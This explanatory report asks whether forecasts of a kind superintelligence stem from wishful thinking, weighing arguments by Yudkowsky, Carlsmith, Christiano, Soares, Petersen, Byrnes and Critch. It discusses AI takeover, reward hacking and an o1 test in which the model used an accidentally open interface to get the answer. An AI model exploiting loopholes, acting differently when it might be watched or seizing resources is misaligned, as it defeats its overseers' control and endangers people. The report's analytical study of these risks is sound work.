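# Motivated reasoning in forecasts that superintelligent AI will be kind

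## What the charge says and where it comes from

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Some people who expect one to arrive forecast a benign future, in which humans and other minds survive and fare well. Others expect extinction or vast suffering, and some of them suspect that the optimists believe in a benign future partly because they cannot bear the alternative. In this report, "the charge" means that suspicion. Accusing optimists of bias does not by itself give a reason to expect a bad outcome.

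Suppose a programmer reads that a superintelligence might kill everybody, and she sleeps badly for a week. Then she reads an argument that any mind clever enough to run the world would also see that cruelty is wrong. She is convinced at once and doesn't look for objections. When a friend asks, she puts the chance of a benign future at 90%. The friend replies that she has talked herself into it because she was frightened.

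The friend has made four claims in one breath, and each needs its own evidence:

1. She dreads the alternative.
2. Dreading an outcome makes people think it less likely.
3. That happened to her, with this belief.
4. Her 90% is therefore less credible than it looks.

The programmer's bad week is fair evidence of dread, though plenty of optimists may never have had one. Psychologists can test whether dread generally makes people judge a feared outcome less likely. Even a solid experimental effect wouldn't show that dread influenced the programmer, who might have found the argument just as convincing when calm. Biased reasoning would make her 90% estimate less credible if her friend had only her word for it, but if she has laid out the argument, he can assess it directly, and her dread doesn't change how good it is.

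### What the optimist assumes, and which horror she fears

The programmer's argument depends on the kindness assumption, the premise that a superintelligence would give some weight to what weaker beings want even if nobody succeeded in making it do so. Many optimists don't rely on this premise. An engineer may think the future will go well because she expects her colleagues to learn how to give AI systems good goals, in which case her forecast depends on their success. The kindness assumption matters if that work fails. It conflicts with a strong reading of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, since on that reading intelligence alone is no reason to expect kindness.

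The alternative that optimists supposedly cannot bear is a horrific universe, which can mean human extinction, a future without anything of value, or suffering on a vast scale. A person who dreads extinction has a motive to believe that a superintelligence would keep humanity alive. It would need to be only slightly kind to do so, because humanity needs only a tiny share of the resources it could control. The same dread could also push someone to conclude that superintelligence is impossible or centuries away, and they would then have no need to believe it would be kind.

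A different fear is that the future will contain nothing of value. The standard example is an AI that turns all available matter into paperclips, leaving nobody to enjoy anything. Someone who has accepted the end of humanity may still dread this, and would be comforted by believing that any very intelligent successor comes to care about beauty, friendship or knowledge. The survival of a few humans in a reserve would not comfort them much. A person who mainly fears vast suffering has a motive to believe that a superintelligence would refuse to create minds in torment, or that digital minds cannot suffer. Extinction may even seem like a relief to that person. So anyone who makes the charge has to say which outcome the optimist is supposed to fear, and check that the optimistic belief would relieve that fear.

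Motives other than dread can also make people optimistic about AI. A manager at an AI company may play down the danger because his bonus and his daughter's university fees depend on the product. A junior researcher may drop her slides on extinction after two senior speakers have sounded confident. These explanations lead to different predictions. If an engineer is optimistic because of her salary, her optimism should fade some time after she leaves the industry. If she is optimistic out of loyalty to a group, her view should shift when her friends change their minds. Optimism caused by dread should depend on how terrible a person finds the alternative, and it can affect a retired teacher who owns no shares and knows nobody in AI. A company's staff also have a financial reason to think their own product is safe, but no obvious one to think that all clever minds turn out kind.

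### Motivated reasoning and the arithmetic of belief

Motivated reasoning is seeking, judging or remembering evidence, mostly unconsciously, in ways that favour a conclusion one wants. Wishful thinking is the form in which people judge an outcome more likely because they want it, or less likely because they dread it. The charge is one of wishful thinking. Confirmation bias, which people often confuse with both, means favouring what one already believes, whether or not one wants it to be true. A man who is convinced that AI will kill his family and dismisses every encouraging result from safety research shows confirmation bias, even though he would love to be wrong.

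Odds make it easier to see where a wish could get in. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1. A Bayes factor is the number by which a piece of evidence multiplies those odds. To find it, divide the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Then:

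new odds = old odds × Bayes factor

Suppose the programmer began at even odds, 1 to 1, and her argument about clever minds deserves a factor of 1.5. She should end at 1.5 to 1, which is 60%. If that argument alone took her to 90%, she must have given it a factor of 9, six times too much. But she could also reach 90% while judging everything she read correctly. Two supporting arguments, each fairly worth a factor of 3, would take her from 1 to 1 to 9 to 1. An opposing argument worth a factor of one third would have brought her back to 3 to 1, or 75%, but she never read it. Or dread may have set her starting odds before she read anything. A friend who checks only the arguments she cites will miss both the argument she didn't read and the effect of dread on her starting odds.

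### Deep atheism

The charge seems to have no single source. Much of its background is in the older essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to take the danger of extinction from AI seriously, who often wrote that nothing in the universe protects anybody. "You are not safe. Ever," he wrote. When his brother Yehuda died at nineteen, he wrote that he had felt no moment of disbelief, because he knew what kind of universe he lived in, while his religious family had to reconcile the death with a benevolent God. He thought the universe was neither good nor evil, because there was no one there to be either.

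The philosopher Joe Carlsmith named this outlook "deep atheism" in *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024). In his terms, a shallow atheist stops believing in God, while a deep atheist also stops trusting nature, traditions, teachers, and intelligence itself, which people can lean on as believers lean on God. As reasons to distrust nature, Carlsmith mentions wasp larvae that eat their way out of living caterpillars, and quotes Richard Dawkins, who called the yearly total of suffering among wild animals "beyond all decent contemplation". Psychologists call the opposite attitude just-world belief, the belief that the world is on the whole fair and orderly, so that people get what they deserve.

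The distrust rests on an argument about starting odds. A detective with a million possible murderers and no clues has no reason to ask whether one particular man did it until something singles that man out. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky treats goodness in the same way. Being good is one particular way to be among very many, so without a God to tie what exists to what ought to exist, a thing picked at random is probably indifferent rather than good or bad. Anyone who proposes that it is good should explain what singled out that possibility. On this reading, Yudkowsky suspects that people often single it out because they wish it were true. This is about as close as the essay comes to stating the charge in general form.

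Carlsmith applies the suspicion to AI through moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anybody wants. If reason gives access to such facts, an AI built to make paperclips might take up moral philosophy, discover that friendship matters more, and change course. He says that betting on this can easily look like a failure to be atheist enough, a last attempt to trust in something. He acknowledges that few moral realists rely on it. Most expect an AI to need something besides intelligence before it behaves well. He is harsher on people who defend realism on the ground that life would be meaningless without it, because they openly treat how horrible it would be if a claim were false as a reason to think it true.

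The essay also contains a good objection to the charge. Carlsmith separates the rule that one should follow the evidence wherever it goes, which he thinks any honest inquirer accepts, from particular judgements about how far to trust particular things. A person could follow the rule perfectly and conclude that her parents are sane and her civilisation competent. Yudkowsky concluded otherwise, but that is a disagreement about facts, and Carlsmith complains that Yudkowsky often attributes such disagreements to a failure to follow the rule. The charge makes this mistake easy, because an optimist who has weighed the evidence differently may give the same probability as one who could not face it.

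Carlsmith himself says that the argument from starting odds is also weaker than it sounds. Evidence can quickly outweigh low starting odds. Most arrangements of atoms are not cars, yet people find their cars every morning. The odds also depend on what one counts as good. If a good universe is one without suffering, most random arrangements of matter qualify, since most matter does not suffer. A person who cares most about suffering therefore starts out more hopeful than Yudkowsky, though the suffering of caterpillars and other animals in nature may lower her hopes.

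Carlsmith says that when he talks with someone unworried about AI and starts to see the world as they do, he sometimes feels a tension ease that he hadn't noticed before. This is only one person's introspection, but it suggests that optimism can bring relief even to someone who hasn't adopted it, and relief is the motive that the charge of motivated reasoning depends on.

Michael Nielsen (2025) took up the idea a year later in *Notes on deep atheism*, with more emphasis on how people come to hold such attitudes. He points out that losing a child to cancer changes a parent at a gut level, rather than by revising a statistic about infant mortality. He lists temperament, culture, emotional response and habit among the influences on whether a person finds the universe friendly, and says reasoned belief is often the least important. If he is right, feeling shapes forecasts of doom as well as kindness.

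Nielsen calls himself an optimistic cosmist, though he says the prospect of superintelligence is testing his habitual optimism. He grants that the universe looks indifferent, but finds it remarkable that tiny physical systems such as human beings can still understand their surroundings and build friendly enclaves in them, through means such as immune systems and courts of law. His hope rests on what people manage to build and doesn't assume that a superintelligence will be kind, so a charge of wishful thinking against him would have to target a different premise.

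### Foxes, rabbits and flour beetles

The best-developed historical example of the charge comes from biology. Before 1966, serious biologists including Vero Wynne-Edwards, Warder Allee and J. L. Brereton believed that predators would limit their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. According to Tooby's *On the False Allure of Group Selection* (2023), Wynne-Edwards argued that selection among groups had widely favoured animals that sacrificed their own reproduction to keep the local population within what its environment could support. Groups that overbred would starve, and restrained groups would spread into the empty territory.

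Yudkowsky's essay *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007) explains what goes wrong. Suppose some foxes raise fewer cubs and leave more rabbits uneaten. The cubs of unrestrained foxes eat those rabbits, and there are more of those cubs. A gene for restraint spreads only if

C/B < F<sub>ST</sub>

where C is the cost to the restrained fox, B is the benefit to its neighbours, and F<sub>ST</sub> measures how closely related neighbours are on average. If restraint costs a fox one cub and feeds two cubs' worth of neighbours, the neighbours must be more closely related than ordinary full siblings. In a simulation that the essay cites, restraint costs 3% of fitness, wholly altruistic groups do twice as well as wholly selfish ones, each group has 25 members, and newcomers from other groups fill a fifth of the places left by deaths. Altruists and egoists then coexist. Double the group size to 50,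 or the cost to 6%, and the egoists take over completely.

Group selection was therefore possible, but it needed conditions that foxes were unlikely to meet, and predators in the wild did not show restraint. Michael Wade created those conditions in a laboratory for *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976). He kept populations of flour beetles and selected among whole populations every 37 days, in one treatment for large numbers of adults and in another for small numbers. After nine rounds, the populations selected for large numbers averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small numbers averaged 20, according to Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (2014).

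Yudkowsky writes that the adult beetles in the small populations "adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae" instead of restraining their breeding. He argues that the biologists began with a beautiful picture of nature in balance, searched for a mechanism that would produce it, and stopped when they found group selection. If they had asked neutrally what such selection would do, he thinks, they would have thought of eating other animals' young long before they thought of restraint.

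The experiment's results were messier. Carlsmith found in the table of averages that adults from populations selected for small size ate eggs and larvae at lower rates than unselected controls did. He found nothing about female larvae in particular. Goldsby and colleagues, however, describe cannibalism as higher where small groups were favoured. Wade's discussion partly reconciles the two accounts, because the small populations differed widely in ways the averages don't show. In some of them cannibalism rose above the control level, while others developed more slowly or had lower fecundity.

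The grim outcome did occur in some populations, and so did something close to the pretty one. Lower fecundity is roughly what Wynne-Edwards had in mind, although here an experimenter brought it about by choosing which populations continued. Yudkowsky's "no" is therefore too strong, but his advice about method is still sound. A biologist who started from harmony would have listed only restraint, while one who set out to list the ways a population can stay small would also have included cannibalism and slow development.

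The case is even weaker as support for the charge. Yudkowsky infers the biologists' motive from the kind of mistake they made and offers no letters, drafts or recollections. The motive he proposes is a taste for harmony, not dread. The biology blog post *oh no not group selection again* (2012) also connects belief in group selection with wishful thinking, but a commenter on the post suspects political motives instead. Motives are easy to propose, and nobody refuted Wynne-Edwards by describing his. Tooby credits logic, mathematical modelling and empirical tests with getting rid of the ideas. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* reports that most researchers consider classical group selection an unlikely route to cooperation because the conditions for it seem so rare, but that the debate continues.

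### Lists of reasons for dismissing AI risk

Some writers on AI risk have made the charge piecemeal, by listing psychological effects that might lead people to underrate the danger. The AI researcher Andrew Critch drew up such a list in 2018 for a research agenda on existential safety, choosing effects he thought had held up despite psychology's many failed replications. He was writing about developers who must judge by intuition whether their own system is safe. They may overestimate their control over it, a tendency for which he cites a meta-analysis of 53 experiments. They may stick with a failing design because they have already invested so much in it, or come to like a system merely because they work with it every day. People's intuitions also respond poorly to scale, which Critch notes could make them either overestimate or underestimate a catastrophic risk.

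A developer who felt no dread of extinction could still be subject to every one of those effects. The one closest to the charge is optimism bias, people's tendency to think they are less likely than their peers to experience things like cancer, divorce or car accidents. Critch argues that this bias would extend to a disaster that would kill the developers, so they might accept that their system could harm some people but not believe that it could kill them. But he defines optimism bias as a comparison with other people, and extinction would kill everyone alike. His list also doesn't cover the assumption that the machine would be kind, because a developer who overestimates her control over it doesn't need to believe it would be kind without that control.

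Another list of this sort illustrates its reasons with five invented people. Four of them dismiss the danger because of career, social pressure, a failure to picture the catastrophe, or annoyance at alarmists. The fifth, the only one who clearly fits the charge, is a scientist who learned as a boy to cope with pain by denying it. Thinking about the risks makes him anxious, so he now insists that they do not exist.

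## The arguments for a kind superintelligence, set out without the wish

People who debate superintelligence tend to change arguments midway. Yudkowsky complains about this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). When he argues that an AI won't leave Earth its sunlight merely because the solar system is large, they answer that the AI will love humans as parents love their children, and they do the reverse if he starts with parental love. He calls the more elaborate hopes "complicated hopium", implying that people believe them because they want to. He recommends taking one argument and deciding which of its steps are valid before asking whether you like the conclusion, which is sound advice whoever is right.

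Optimists have at least four separate arguments for expecting a kind superintelligence. Some steps in these arguments rest on evidence, meaning that somebody has observed, measured or proved them. Others rest on analogy, usually from humans to machines. A few rest on neither, so readers have to estimate their probability by intuition, and wishful thinking can bias those estimates most.

### A little kindness is enough

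Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that a superintelligence completely indifferent to humans would kill them. It could use the energy in living things. If it enclosed the Sun in solar collectors, Earth would freeze. And people who have built one superintelligence could build another, so leaving them alone would be risky. He compares humans to horses, whose numbers fell steeply once cars replaced them, and which are still around because some people like having them.

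Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks total indifference to humans is possible but not the most likely danger. In a reply to Soares, he guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. Because the gain would be so small, he argued, even a tiny preference for or against keeping humans alive would determine whether the AI killed them.

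Part of that sum is astronomy. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region that a civilisation could ever influence the "affectable universe". *A Map of the Universe* has a rough count of the stars in it: radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ of them, and no spacecraft can outrun a radio signal. If an AI took all of those stars and spared the Sun, it would give up

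1 / (2 × 10²¹) = 5 × 10⁻²²

of the total. Yudkowsky works with a single star. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky, so an AI that left a gap in its collectors for Earth would lose that share of the Sun's output. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. On the same scale, sparing the whole solar system out of every reachable star would cost Arnault less than a hundred-millionth of a cent.

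Christiano's figures are far larger than 5 × 10⁻²². A trillionth of the reachable stars is still 2 billion of them. The difference comes from delay. An AI that industrialised as fast as it could would destroy the human habitat, and Christiano guesses that keeping Earth liveable would slow it down by something like a month. Distant galaxies move out of reach as space expands, so an AI that starts later can reach less. If, for illustration, each year of delay loses a ten-billionth of everything reachable, the loss from a month is about 1 part in 120 billion, which falls inside his range.

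Yudkowsky answers that a low price doesn't give anyone a motive to pay it. Arnault could send a stranger $77, but whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Even if he gave away his entire fortune in gifts of $77, he would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are many more possible causes than that. The star count therefore shows that kindness would take only a small share of a superintelligence's resources, but not that a superintelligence would want to be kind.

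Christiano uses humans as evidence that a superintelligence might want to be kind. He thinks humans would collectively spend well over a millionth of their resources on what weaker creatures want. A trillionth would be about $100 a year for all of humanity, and people would pay more than that to preserve the environment, to help aliens or even to treat fictional characters well. This concern for others evolved without any deliberate effort to produce it. He adds that a mind with messy preferences made of many parts has many chances to include a small kind one.

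Humanity is only one case, though, and perhaps people single out kindness as a trait to expect in other minds only because humans happen to have it. Christiano replies that any species about to build a superintelligence would ask whether it would be kind, so humans didn't choose the question to suit themselves. He accepts that the objection would work against someone who predicted that AI will like art because humans do.

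Yudkowsky, by Christiano's account, lists about ten accidents that made humans kind, such as having to trade favours and using empathy to predict one another, and concludes that machines are very unlikely to repeat them. Christiano concludes instead that if ten unrelated things each make a species a little kinder, another kind of mind will probably have a few such influences of its own. He takes more seriously the argument that evolution shaped humans mostly while they were still fairly stupid, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets cleverer. That continued training could remove any kindness that doesn't improve the AI's performance, but he thinks this would happen only if kindness were a handicap during training.

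Soares's better reply is that caring about humans need not mean giving them what they want. If an AI set aside a trillionth of its resources to grant people's wishes, only the most careful people would come out alive and well. It might also have to decide whether satisfying a baby includes letting it grow up. Soares doubts that even humans are kind in the way Christiano means. He says he might pay $5 to satisfy all the fish in the world, but not if the same $5 could turn them into creatures that understand friendship, even though no fish asked for that. A superintelligence could likewise try to improve humans and change them all so much that their families wouldn't recognise them.

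Christiano finds this a strange picture of kindness. People who see that someone hates their help usually try a different kind of help, and they don't need a complete theory of the other person's good to avoid murdering him. Soares worries about help that nobody resists, where people agree to each step and end up somewhere they would have refused to go at the start. During the exchange he moved slightly towards thinking that an AI might keep humans and warp them rather than kill them, and said the argument might support at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of that. Another participant pointed out that a mind with room for a trillionth of kindness also has room for a trillionth of pleasure in power over others. Christiano agrees that an AI might care about humans in ways that hurt them, but he was arguing against the claim that it wouldn't care at all.

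A small preference for kindness also has to last. If many AIs compete for resources and design their own successors, the ones that devote none to humans have a slight advantage in every generation. Kindness would then survive only if the AIs learned to make binding agreements with each other before competition wore it away.

In this argument, the number of stars and the existence of some human kindness are evidence. How much a delay would lose is Christiano's guess. Extending kindness from humans to machines is an analogy from a single case. Neither the evidence nor the analogy gives much support to the last step, that the care would take a form people could live with and would survive competition. A frightened reader could easily skip this step, because the claim that an AI would give up almost nothing by sparing us already sounds like a conclusion. Christiano himself thinks an AI takeover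 has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, most probably because AI systems at war with each other would grab resources or rush to industrialise.

### Intelligence brings ethics

Soares cites the orthogonality thesis to explain why making an AI care even slightly would be almost as hard as making it care properly. But the thesis concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It allows for both kind and cruel superintelligences, and doesn't imply that either is more common. To conclude that a superintelligence probably won't care about humans, Soares also needs a view about how it would get its goals.

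The philosopher Petersen offers a different view in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016). He builds it mostly from premises in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), the source of the distressing scenario he wants to test. He begins with the AI that maximises paperclips, a goal that nobody can write down completely. It is unclear, for example, whether the goal includes staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips that nobody can use because the AI has turned all the paper and all the people into paperclips. Programmers could settle some of these questions in advance but never all of them, so the AI would have to learn what its goal is.

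It is hard to explain how an AI could learn a final goal. If it changes its goal for a reason, then the source of that reason was its real goal all along, and if it changes its goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen points to Scrooge, who comes to value company over money. Scrooge seems to have improved, and saying that he always wanted happiness explains very little, because happiness is too vague to guide his choices. Petersen thinks people fill in vague aims by looking for coherence. They adjust what they want and what they believe until the two fit together, and any part can be revised.

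Petersen then argues that coherence must extend over time. His example is Hortense, a character invented by the philosopher Sharon Street, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. But she knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there. He says that a coherent agent must be able to count on the cooperation of its later selves. Software can copy itself, split, and swap memories, so for an AI there would be no sharp line between a later self and a separate successor with the same goals.

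Petersen thinks Bostrom should agree with him up to this point. He then adds that the line is also blurred looking backwards. The AI would see its human designers as earlier stages of the same project and would try to work out why they wanted paperclips, which was presumably to hold paper together for living people. Even if a designer were a mad scientist bent on revenge, her aims would have grown out of other people's aims. The AI would end up reconciling everyone's goals, and Petersen thinks this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

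The backward step is the weak one. An AI has a reason to preserve its goals in its successors, because successors who share those goals will help achieve them. It has no such reason to change its goals to suit its predecessors, because doing so would not help achieve anything it now wants. A daughter can know that her parents had her so that she would run their shop, and still choose another career. Petersen could reply that an AI still learning its goal has no settled goal to protect. That reply works only if the AI stays undecided until it has considered everybody, and if its partly formed goals already favour the people who made it.

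Coherence alone won't make superintelligences lean towards kindness. Petersen himself cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who thinks a thoroughly coherent Caligula could aim to maximise suffering. Petersen also concedes that some goals might be simple enough to write down. A company could specify a paperclip's exact alloy, shape and size, and tell the AI to make as many as possible. If that were enough to start a superintelligence, he says, we would still be in serious trouble.

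The difficulty programmers have in specifying goals is evidence for the opening of the argument. Scrooge and Hortense are analogies from human life, though Hortense is closer to a proof that one odd set of preferences is self-defeating. Neither evidence nor analogy supports the step back to the designers, and the conclusion that a superintelligence will be kind depends on that step.

Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. His argument has roughly seven steps, from the vagueness of goals to the claim that reconciling everyone's goals is ethics. A reader who gives each step an 84% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at 30%. At 90% a step she gets 48%, and at 75% she gets 13%. If she is slightly too generous at every step, her final estimate can be far too high even though no single error is large enough to notice.

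Petersen describes himself as playing devil's advocate and warns that risks this large can lead to wishful thinking. He also says that reading Bostrom's book lowered his estimate.

### Human text and human feedback

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn by predicting text that people wrote, and developers then train them further on people's ratings of their answers. An optimist can argue that models pick up a good deal of human decency from this training, since most writers aren't ruthless and most raters reward consideration. Christiano made a version of this point to Soares, saying that AI systems learn to imitate people who are known to be kind, in settings where everyone expects them to at least appear kind. If weaker pressures than these left humans with some kindness, he saw no reason to be sure that machines would have none.

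Only half of this argument depends on the kindness assumption. Nobody collected the training text to make AI kind, so any decency AI learns from it is a lucky side effect. But the ratings are a deliberate attempt to produce good behaviour, so if they work, that behaviour is intended.

Tyrants and torturers also wrote some of the human text that AI systems learn from, and a system that can imitate anyone can imitate them. Even ordinary human kindness might do little to protect a weaker species, since people spend some money on protecting animals but far more on eating them.

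In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Steven Byrnes (2026) argues against an imaginary optimist who points to humans and language models as evidence that minds are rarely ruthless. Byrnes agrees that ruthlessness is a strange and specific thing to expect, but he argues for it from what a superintelligence would have to accomplish. An AI that founds companies and runs them for years, or invents new branches of science, can't be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds the ones that work. He thinks only two explanations hold up in practice.

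Byrnes considers two explanations for how an AI could be competent. The first is imitation, in which the AI predicts what a skilled human would do and then does it. Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their abilities this way, and he accepts that imitation doesn't make them ruthless by default, because the people they imitate aren't ruthless. The second is consequentialism, by which he means having desires about the future and searching for actions that fulfil them. AI systems that learn by reinforcement, through trial and reward, work like this, and programmers have often seen them exploit loopholes in the reward. In such a system, a rule against lying becomes a rule against getting caught, and a rule that it's good if the human is happy becomes a drive to maximise the probability that he is happy, which the AI could do by forcibly drugging him.

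Byrnes then presents the optimist with two possible futures, and he expects ruthlessness by default in both. In one, language models keep relying on imitation and never get far beyond what humans have already worked out, so developers eventually reach superintelligence with a different design that uses consequentialism. In the other, developers push language models to superintelligence, which they can do only by adding consequentialism.

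In the discussion below the essay, Byrnes explains why he thinks language models can't rely on imitation indefinitely. He imagines millions of them sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a similar position invented language, science and industry with nobody to copy. To match them, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would accumulate, so Byrnes thinks they would have to choose ideas by what achieves goals. After enough centuries, the original human text would have little influence left.

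Humans are also the best evidence against Byrnes's view. By his own account, they did all their inventing through consequentialism, yet most of them are not ruthless. He attributes this to social instincts, which humans evolved and which nobody yet knows how to build into an AI. One commenter asks why human text couldn't supply the equivalent, since a model that had absorbed human motives might keep them when it began to pursue goals of its own. Byrnes answers that a language model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but can't imitate how that person changes in between well enough to learn an unfamiliar subject in the same way.

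The commenter also points out that reinforcement makes up a growing part of language model training. This weakens Byrnes's claim that the models' abilities come almost entirely from imitation. It doesn't help the optimist much, because Byrnes expects the ruthlessness to come from reinforcement. The commenter, too, expects developers to produce ruthless systems by accident unless they know exactly what they are doing or get extremely lucky.

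Observations of how models behave bear on part of this dispute. Byrnes's concession in February 2026 that imitation doesn't produce ruthlessness carries some weight because he is a pessimist, but it is a claim about training, not a study of particular models. OpenAI's own account of its 2024 model o1, which Yudkowsky quotes, is less reassuring. It describes a security test in which the program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had accidentally left open, and used it to start a new copy of the program with an added command that printed the answer. OpenAI had trained o1 by reinforcement on chains of reasoning that led to correct answers, and Yudkowsky expects more of this persistence as companies train on harder problems. The episode shows that a model trained on a great deal of human text could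 find a route to success that its testers hadn't intended, although nothing it did was cruel and a diligent employee might have done the same.

There is evidence that language models learn from human examples and that reinforcement can reward loopholes. Humans are the analogy for a mind that pursues goals and stays decent. No one has observed whether decent habits would last while an AI trained far beyond human ability, and an optimist who assumes they would is relying on hope or on a theory. Byrnes's two claims, that only two explanations exist and that only consequentialism leads to superintelligence, are also theory. When he published *sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* in June 2026, he still saw good reasons to strongly expect a ruthless superintelligence unless somebody makes a technical breakthrough first.

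### Norms among civilisations that never meet

Critch's argument starts from acausal trade, the idea that two parties with no means of contact could still make a deal if each could work out what the other would do. Suppose a distant civilisation loves paperclips and humans love happy animals. Humans might make a few paperclips because they reason that the other civilisation will then look after some animals, and that civilisation might reason likewise. In the usual stories, each civilisation runs a simulation of the other, which contains a simulation of the first, and so on without end.

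Critch thinks the simulations are unnecessary, because each side can write a proof about the other instead. He relies on a result in logic called Payor's lemma. Let x be the statement that both civilisations follow some norm, and read □x as "x is provable". The lemma is that if □(□x → x) → x holds, then x holds. In words, suppose both will follow the norm once they can prove that a proof of their following it would be enough to make them follow it. Then they will follow it. The proof takes six lines:

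1. x → (□x → x), which is true of any statement.
2. □x → □(□x → x), because whatever follows from x is provable if x is.
3. □(□x → x) → x, which is the assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because line 4 now has a proof.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

So the parties can agree without an endless regress. Critch cares less about individual bargains than about the norms that a great many civilisations would reach by this kind of reasoning, which he calls "acausal normalcy". He expects them to include respect for boundaries, such as cell membranes, people's skins and houses, and national borders. Respecting a boundary means getting consent before crossing it. A rule against entering someone's home without permission seems to matter more than a rule about copying this season's fashions, and Critch suspects the difference would be apparent far beyond Earth. The same principle would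 require aliens to get humanity's consent before visiting.

If a superintelligence followed this norm, humans would be fairly safe. But line 3 of the proof assumes that the parties are already willing to follow the norm on certain conditions, so the lemma doesn't apply to a superintelligence without that willingness. The proof also works for any norm. If x were "the strong may ignore the weak", a group of powerful civilisations could settle on it just as easily.

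Power makes the difficulty worse. A weak civilisation gains a lot from mutual restraint, and one that knows it has no equals gains little. Christiano has suggested that humans could still offer something. Suppose that humans keep control of AI in some other part of reality. They could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have beaten humanity, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that seems to have won on Earth couldn't be sure that it wasn't in one of these simulations, so sparing humans might be a sensible precaution. It would pay whenever

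chance of being in such a test × reward > cost of sparing humans

Christiano thinks people would give up much more than a billionth of a universe to survive. Suppose the AI's reward for sparing humans is exactly a billionth. If sparing them requires giving up a trillionth, the AI should do it as long as the chance that it is being tested is above 1 in 1,000. If it requires giving up a billionth, that reward is never enough, and humans would have to offer more.

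Oliver Habryka, another participant in the debate, points out that this leaves the hope partly circular. Humans have something to offer only if they had some chance of ending up in control, so the bargain depends on how likely they were to solve the technical problem it is supposed to get around. Soares says a related theory of cooperation between distant civilisations has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked at it closely. He finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but doesn't think people mean this when they ask whether it will leave them alone.

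The lemma is the only step in the four arguments that has been proved. The boundaries of cells, houses and countries are an analogy, and an imperfect one, because people have often crossed them by force. Neither the lemma nor the analogy supports the claim that a superintelligence would be willing to accept the norm.

Critch writes that acausal normalcy does not solve existential safety, the problem of keeping humanity from being wiped out, and he strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't discover its norms and obey them automatically. He had heard that thinking about acausal trade had harmed some people's mental health, and he wanted to reassure them that the subject is less frightening than its reputation. He did not offer the norms as a reason to expect a benign future.

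## Whether dreading an outcome makes it seem less likely

Each of these four arguments has a step that readers must judge by intuition, and a frightened reader may accept that step too easily. The friend who accused the programmer of talking herself into optimism assumed this, but fear might instead make a bad outcome seem more likely. A mother whose son is an hour late, for example, may overestimate the chance that he has been in a car crash. Economists and psychologists have tried to find out which effect dread has, often by frightening volunteers a little and asking what they see or expect.

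### Comfort and its cost

Economists often model wishful thinking as a trade-off. An optimistic belief makes a person feel better now, but to hold it against the evidence she has to ignore part of what she knows, and she may make worse decisions. In these models, she settles, without choosing to, on the belief beyond which the added comfort would no longer outweigh the added drawbacks.

To put this in symbols, let p be the probability of the dreaded outcome that she would reach honestly, and q the probability she ends up believing. Let L be how bad the outcome is, and λ how far comfort sways her beliefs. Her discomfort is then λLq, which shrinks as q falls. For the cost of departing from the evidence, the usual measure of distance between two sets of probabilities is relative entropy:

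D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. D is zero when q equals p and grows as q moves away, slowly at first and then faster. She settles where the total, λLq + D, is as small as possible. At that point a tiny reduction in q saves exactly as much discomfort as it adds in cost, so the slope of the total is zero:

λL + ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p)) = 0

Moving the terms around and removing the logarithms gives

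q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × exp(−λL)

Her odds are the honest odds multiplied by exp(−λL). Dread changes her belief just as evidence with that Bayes factor would, even though she has no such evidence.

Suppose the evidence supports a 30% probability of a horrific universe, which is odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. If λL is 1, dread multiplies the odds by 0.37, and she believes the probability is about 14%. If λL is 2, the multiplier is 0.14, and she believes it is about 5%. If a benign future is the only alternative, she would tell her friend that its chance was 86% or 95% instead of 70%. Very strong evidence protects her to some extent. If the evidence supported a probability of 99%, even λL = 2 would lower her estimate only to 93%.

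The most important prediction for the charge of motivated reasoning is that worse outcomes distort beliefs more. Doubling L squares the multiplier. Since a horrific universe is about as bad as anything people can imagine, dread of it should distort beliefs more than dread of a parking fine.

L has to mean how bad the outcome feels, though, not how many people it kills. If L counted deaths, a man who shades his odds of one fatal accident by 1%, so that λL is 0.01 for a single death, would have a λL of 10,000 for a war that kills a million people. He would be unable to believe that any such war could happen, but people do believe that such wars can happen.

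### Electric shocks and lost money

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, tested a close relative of this model in five experiments with 1,714 people. Their cost of self-deception grows with the square of the distance between the honest belief and the chosen one, and they add a prize for accuracy. That gives

shift in belief = (proneness to anxiety × chance of a shock × badness of the shock) ÷ (prize for accuracy + 2 × difficulty of fooling oneself)

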